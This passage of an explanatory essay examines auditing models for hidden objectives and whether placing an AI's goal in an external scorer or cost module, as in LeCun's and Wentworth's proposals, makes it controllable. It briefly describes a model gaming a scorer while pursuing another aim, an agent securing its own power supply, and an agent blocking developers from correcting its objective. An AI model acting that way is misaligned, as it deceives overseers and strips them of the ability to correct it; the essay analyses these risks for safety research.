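The researchers already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without that list would know that chocolate was worth investigating, but not whether the model added it to recipes or left it out. The method still provides a starting point, which simpler ones may not. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that simple tests based only on the model's outputs failed to uncover the hidden objective in this version of Llama.

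Audits based on behaviour can also find goals that don't exist. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes an automated auditor that questioned models with hidden preferences. In about 25% of sessions, it reported a bias towards nuclear energy, which nobody had trained into the models. The paper therefore counts how often independent sessions find the same preference instead of relying on a single positive result.

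*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a reward from a tuned model's behaviour, then uses it to train the original base model. If this training run closely follows one that uses the true reward, the inferred reward is probably good. A real auditor wouldn't have the true reward, but could still compare the new model's behaviour with that of the model under investigation.

Developers can also test a fine-tuned model's behaviour before release without working out its goal, just as they can test a guided decoder with fixed settings.

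### Auditing the scorer or the tuned model

No known study has had auditors search for the same unknown goal in both a reward model and a language model tuned to pursue it. The closest evidence comes from *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which measures one known bias in both models. The bias, which was present in the preference data used for training, favoured responses containing the term "AI".

The implicit reward of a model trained with DPO favoured the biased response in 74.4% of cases. Explicit reward models trained on the same data favoured it in 62.6% to 96.8% of cases. The researchers could therefore measure the bias with either kind of reward once they knew what to test for. The experiment doesn't show which kind would have helped an auditor discover it.

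The same experiments show a limit of inspecting a scorer on its own. Four reward models from outside the experiment, including SARM, favoured the biased response in only 12.9% to 30.3% of cases in the keyword test. Yet in best-of-n, all four gave higher average rewards to the biased candidates, which may have differed from the others in more than the keyword. An auditor who had run only the keyword test would have passed all four, so an audit also needs to score candidates from the base model that the scorer will guide.

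## Does moving the goal outside the weights separate it from the model?

In reward-guided decoding, the added objective sits in a separate component, but the scorer and the base model still produce the output together. This bears on a broader hope in AI research, that people could control a system more easily if its goal sat outside the parts that learn. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers can divide an AI system into a predictor, an objective and a search.
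2. The objective then determines what the system pursues.
3. People can write that objective, and correct it if it is wrong.
4. Systems built this way can compete with systems whose goals are trained in.

If all four are true, people can control a system by getting one component right.

### LeCun's built-in objective and Wentworth's hidden one

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, has worked out the argument in most detail. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), he proposes an agent made of separate modules, which plans as follows:

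1. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
2. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
3. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, where lower is better, and the agent adds these up.
4. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total.
5. The agent carries out the first action and starts again.

The Trajectory Transformer plans in much the same way but uses reward instead of cost. LeCun's cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers basic drives, such as staying upright or avoiding extreme heat. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so it is a kind of value function. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. He also argues that writing an objective is simpler than programming each behaviour, and more robust, because the agent can adapt when conditions change.

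He has since called this approach "objective-driven AI". In August 2025, he described systems that can act only to achieve specific goals, within guardrails, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. The guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not running people over. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that such systems would be safe by construction, much as careful engineering and regulation make aircraft safe.

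LeCun doesn't think today's guided language models fulfill this plan. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he calls generating many responses and picking the best "a very primitive form" of search. He wants the search to operate on abstract representations of the world instead of on tokens. Failures of guided decoding therefore don't refute his proposal, although his design shares some of their causes.

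John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, hopes to find a separable objective inside models that nobody designed to have one. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a trained model contains both a general-purpose search process and an internal concept of something people would want the search to aim for, such as what the user intends. Researchers would locate both and rewire the search to aim at the concept.

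Wentworth claims that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a model ends up pursuing a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. It would leave outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal. He doesn't consider the strategy robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

### Can developers divide the system?

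Wentworth's strategy fails if trained models don't contain a search that anyone can redirect. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks they probably won't. In the comments on Wentworth's post, he calls the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments behind it. He also says search is inefficient compared with heuristics (rules of thumb suited to a particular task). *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) adds that the concept researchers want to aim at may exist inside the model but be very fuzzy.

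Wentworth replies that people can take on almost any job. He lists tasks one colleague has had to do, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. This is decent evidence that people can search flexibly, but it doesn't show that the search sits in one place where somebody could rewire it.

LeCun's agent and a guided decoder avoid this problem because their designers create the divisions. But a module may still learn things its label doesn't suggest. A commenter on *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) warns that the actor and the critic may each develop a partial world model, and that information about values may leak into the world model.

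The base model in guided decoding is not a neutral predictor. It is often a chatbot already trained with RLHF or DPO, so its probabilities favour some goals before a scorer is attached. Even a model trained only on raw text has learned to imitate writers who had goals.

Byrnes is sceptical of LeCun's plan but still sees value in separating the world model from the critic. Even if each is a mess of a trillion numbers, researchers know where it is stored, what role it plays and how it is updated, which gives them more ways to intervene. He seems right, but researchers who know where a component is stored can still be far from knowing what it will do.

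### Does the objective determine what the system pursues?

A scorer can only choose among the candidates that the base model proposes. Suppose a base model tends to recommend one company's password manager, and the scorer rates advice for clarity and accuracy but can't detect the bias. If all 100 candidates recommend that product, best-of-100 sampling returns the highest-scoring one, which still recommends it. Sampling more candidates improves the writing but doesn't remove the bias.

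Stronger guidance doesn't reduce the bias either. Suppose 90% of the base model's responses are biased, and biased and unbiased responses have the same distribution of rewards. Tilting then multiplies the total probability of both groups by the same factor, so 90% of responses are biased at every λ.

Now suppose the developer discovers the bias and adds a penalty large enough to put every biased response below every unbiased one. Best-of-n then returns a biased response only when all n candidates are biased:

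| Biased responses from the base model | Best-of-100, scorer can't detect bias | Best-of-10, with penalty | Best-of-100, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is the worst case for an external goal, because the scorer has the correct objective and it makes no difference. A person reading a log of the candidates might not notice the problem either, because there would be no unbiased response to compare with the others.

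The shared flaw could also be a goal. The Llama model with hidden false beliefs about reward models, if used as a base model, would presumably keep adding chocolate to recipes under any scorer whose ratings didn't depend on it. A more capable model might learn to write whatever a scorer rates highly while pursuing some other aim. This is speculative, but keeping the scorer in a separate file wouldn't prevent it.

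Shah writes that in systems that consider a limited number of plans, "most of the action is in which plans were generated in the first place". A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for text. If the base model's uncertainty averages 0.5 nats per token, singling out a typical 320-token response takes about 160 nats of information. Best-of-100 sampling supplies at most 3.6 nats, or about 2%.

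However, a small amount of information can change an important outcome. If a base model is equally likely to refuse a dangerous request or comply with it, choosing between the two takes only about 0.7 nats. External goals therefore work best when the base model already produces both good and bad options and the scorer can tell them apart.

*Is Interpretability All We Need?* (2023) suggests looking beyond the text, using detectors that raise a warning when a language model is simulating an agent with undesirable attributes. If the warning comes on while the model is writing a plan for a disarmament conference, for example, the system discards the text and tries again. Such a detector could catch a flaw that doesn't show in the response. It wouldn't supply a good candidate if none existed, but returning nothing is better than returning a dangerous answer.

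LeCun could also reply that his actor isn't limited to choosing among a language model's habitual responses, because it can adjust a plan directly to lower its cost. That weakens the objection, but his cost module scores predicted states, so a harm that the world model fails to predict doesn't raise the plan's cost.

There is a further difficulty in his design. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of several terms, and another module, the configurator, sets the weights for each task. The terms are immutable but their influence isn't. Suppose the agent compares two plans:

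| Plan | Task cost | Harm cost | Total with equal weights | Total with harm weighted at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The agent chooses the careful plan with equal weights and the fast one with the lower weight, although neither cost term has changed. A guardrail would need a fixed minimum weight, or a veto over plans that violate the guardrail. Otherwise the configurator partly determines what the agent pursues.

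Wentworth and Shah also disagree about whether a search can take on a new goal without other changes. Shah's example is A*, a path-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance. He argues that a new goal would require a new estimate. Wentworth answers that a search can generate its own estimate. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works for any start and finish. In text generation, the value function provides this kind of estimate, and nobody has found a similar simplification that would produce one for any goal. A new reward generally requires training a new value function, which supports Shah's argument.

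### Can people write the objective?

Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent controllable or kind. Some of the drives LeCun suggests could work against control. An agent with a "hunger" for electricity has a reason to secure its own supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing hunger wouldn't solve the problem, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence.

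LeCun also suggests drives for kindness, such as rewarding the agent when nearby humans are joyful. He doesn't explain how to write one, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his version, people label video frames for joy, praise and pain, a network learns to predict the labels, and the developers freeze the network and put it in the cost module. The agent could then get a high score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin drips, since they would be delighted and thank it.

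The example is extreme, but it illustrates two ordinary technical problems. The frozen network has to rate situations unlike any in its training data, and the critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Reward models and value functions have the same problems in guided decoding. The agent's search makes these problems worse, as search does in guided decoding, because it favours plans whose cost the agent underestimates.

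One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module would read the world model's internal representation instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might lessen the first problem, but people would then have to label representations they can't easily understand. The representations would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed fixed, so the module would end up misreading them.

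Another commenter proposed making the world model change more slowly. Its higher levels might need to stay much the same for five years at a time, so that safety checks and people's understanding could keep up. That might work, but the agent couldn't revise its deepest assumptions about the world for years.

LeCun's defenders can fairly say that his paper is a sketch and leaves every component vague. Byrnes anticipates this objection and replies that the objective differs from the other components, because researchers who solved everything else first would know how to build capable agents with no concern for people. His criticism shows only that the premise is unproven, and he thinks a solution may well exist, since human brains sometimes produce kindness.

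Another part of the premise is that people can correct a mistaken objective, which is easier with guided decoding than with LeCun's agent. An operator can replace a faulty scorer or reduce n within minutes. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost closed to outside modification as well as to learning, which would protect a bad objective as much as a good one. Developers could presumably fix it in the next version, unless the current agent prevented them.

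Best-of-n limits how much more likely any output can become. This reduces the damage a badly written objective can do, but it also preserves the base model's own tendencies. The base model still determines most of the behaviour when selection is gentle, and making selection more aggressive gives the scorer's mistakes more influence. A developer can choose a level in between, but an external goal has full control only when selection is so strong that errors in the goal do the most harm.

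### Can such systems compete?

LeCun's paper gives a reason to doubt that the goal would stay outside the weights. He calls full planning "onerous" because it ties up the agent's only world model and allows just one complex task at a time. He proposes training a policy network to reproduce the actions that planning finds. This moves the goal into the policy's weights, so the policy can respond at once without using the world model or the cost module.

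Beren Millidge generalises this distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimiser searches for a good answer to each new problem. An amortised optimiser learns from many solved problems and then produces an answer in a single step. A chess engine that examines thousands of positions is optimising directly, while a network trained to guess the engine's move is amortised, because the computation used in training is spread over all its later uses. An ordinary language model is also amortised. Best-of-n adds direct optimisation to it, and a value function is an amortised model that guides a direct search.

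Amortisation saves compute when many people want the same goal. Suppose a developer runs best-of-16 on 100,000 prompts and trains the base model on the winners. This requires generating 1.6 million responses, and the training uses roughly as much compute as generating another 300,000. The trained model then generates one response per answer instead of 16, so it recovers the compute after about 127,000 answers, ignoring the compute used for scoring.

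*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution directly. When no single response is very likely, that distribution gives a response y a probability of about

π_ref(y | x) × n × F(y)^(n−1)

where F(y) is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than y. With n = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Taking logarithms shows that matching this target is the same as maximising the penalised RLHF objective with log F(y) as the reward and λ = n − 1. Training can also proceed in rounds, since best-of-2 applied to a model that already reproduces best-of-2 gives best-of-4.

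A model trained to imitate best-of-n sampling generates one sample instead of n and doesn't need a scorer at inference. But the training only approximates best-of-n, so the trained model isn't guaranteed to stay within best-of-n's limit on how far the output distribution can shift from the base model's.

Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, tested both sides of the trade. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to write the chemical formulas of drug-like molecules with requested properties, such as a certain weight. To pursue a new reward, the method takes a sample of property lists, rates each list with the reward formula, and scores each next token by

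log π(token | prefix) + λ × average of [ rating × log( π(token | prefix, properties) / π(token | prefix) ) ]

The ratings are standardised, so good lists have positive ratings and bad lists have negative ones. Suppose the method uses one list rated +1 and one rated −1. If a token has probability 0.3 given the good list and 0.1 given the bad one, guidance with λ = 2 multiplies the token's weight by 3 before renormalisation.

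The researchers compared this guidance with reinforcement learning on 24 reward formulas. On their scale, the unguided model scores 0 and the reward calculated for an ideal set of properties is 1:

| Method | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance with 8 property lists | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Guidance with 64 property lists | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.51 | 0.59 |
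| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Guidance did well for a method that needs no training for each new reward, but it takes one extra model pass per token for every property list. Reinforcement learning's higher mean comes partly from a few reward formulas where it found molecules very unlike the training data. On a formula that rewards heavy, drug-like molecules, reinforcement learning reached 2.84, while guidance never passed 0.59. Guidance could choose only tokens that already had fairly high probability under the base model. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the extra reward came from good chemistry or from exploiting the formula.

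They then used the guided model as a teacher, training the base model to match it for fifty steps before switching to ordinary reinforcement learning. This reached high rewards much faster than reinforcement learning alone. Longer imitation eventually made the model diverge, and alternating imitation with reinforcement learning was unstable. They believe the guidance became outdated as the model it guided changed. The experiment involved small molecules and exact formulas, so it provides little evidence about human preferences, but it shows how naturally guidance can become a stage of training.

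Once a developer has trained the goal into the model's weights, the scorer no longer determines what the model does. It remains a record of what the developer intended, and the model may have learned something slightly different. The developer could keep the scorer running as a check on the trained model. LeCun's agent could do this too, with its policy producing the first draft of a plan and its cost module evaluating it. This is somewhat slower than using the trained model alone, but a developer might accept that for high-stakes decisions.

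A similar disagreement arose over Wentworth's strategy. One commenter compared general search with Stockfish, a chess engine whose speed depends on heuristics for winning. If it had to maximise its number of pawns instead, most of those heuristics would be useless. The commenter expected retargeted systems to lose to specialised ones for the same reason. Another replied that an inefficient retargeted system could still be good enough if competition was limited or developers retargeted all the relevant systems.

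LeCun's own architecture can't settle this question yet. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to build systems based on world models, but LeCun said in June 2026 that the applications were "not going to happen next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

### What laboratories do with scorers

Labs' own documents from 2025 and 2026 describe scorers in both roles. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of BOND among the methods used to train its open models. Anyone who downloads Gemma 3 gets weights that reflect the scorer's selection, but doesn't get the scorer.

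Anthropic used a scorer at inference for some of the results in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the high-compute version sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke existing tests and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. This raised the score of Claude Opus 4, which had already been fully trained, from 72.5% to 79.4%.

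*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) combines proof writing and grading in one model. DeepSeek trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs and used it as the reward model for a proof-writing model. At inference, the proof-writing model also graded candidate proofs, including its own, so the search's explicit score came from the same weights as the proofs. DeepSeek pursued scoring at inference even though it had reported failures with process rewards and tree search in its R1 work earlier that year.

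The scorers that Anthropic and DeepSeek use at inference, like the value model in *KARL*, estimate whether work is correct or likely to succeed. LeCun's guardrails would cover much more than that. None of these documents describes a system that relies on an external scorer alone for honesty, obedience or concern for people.
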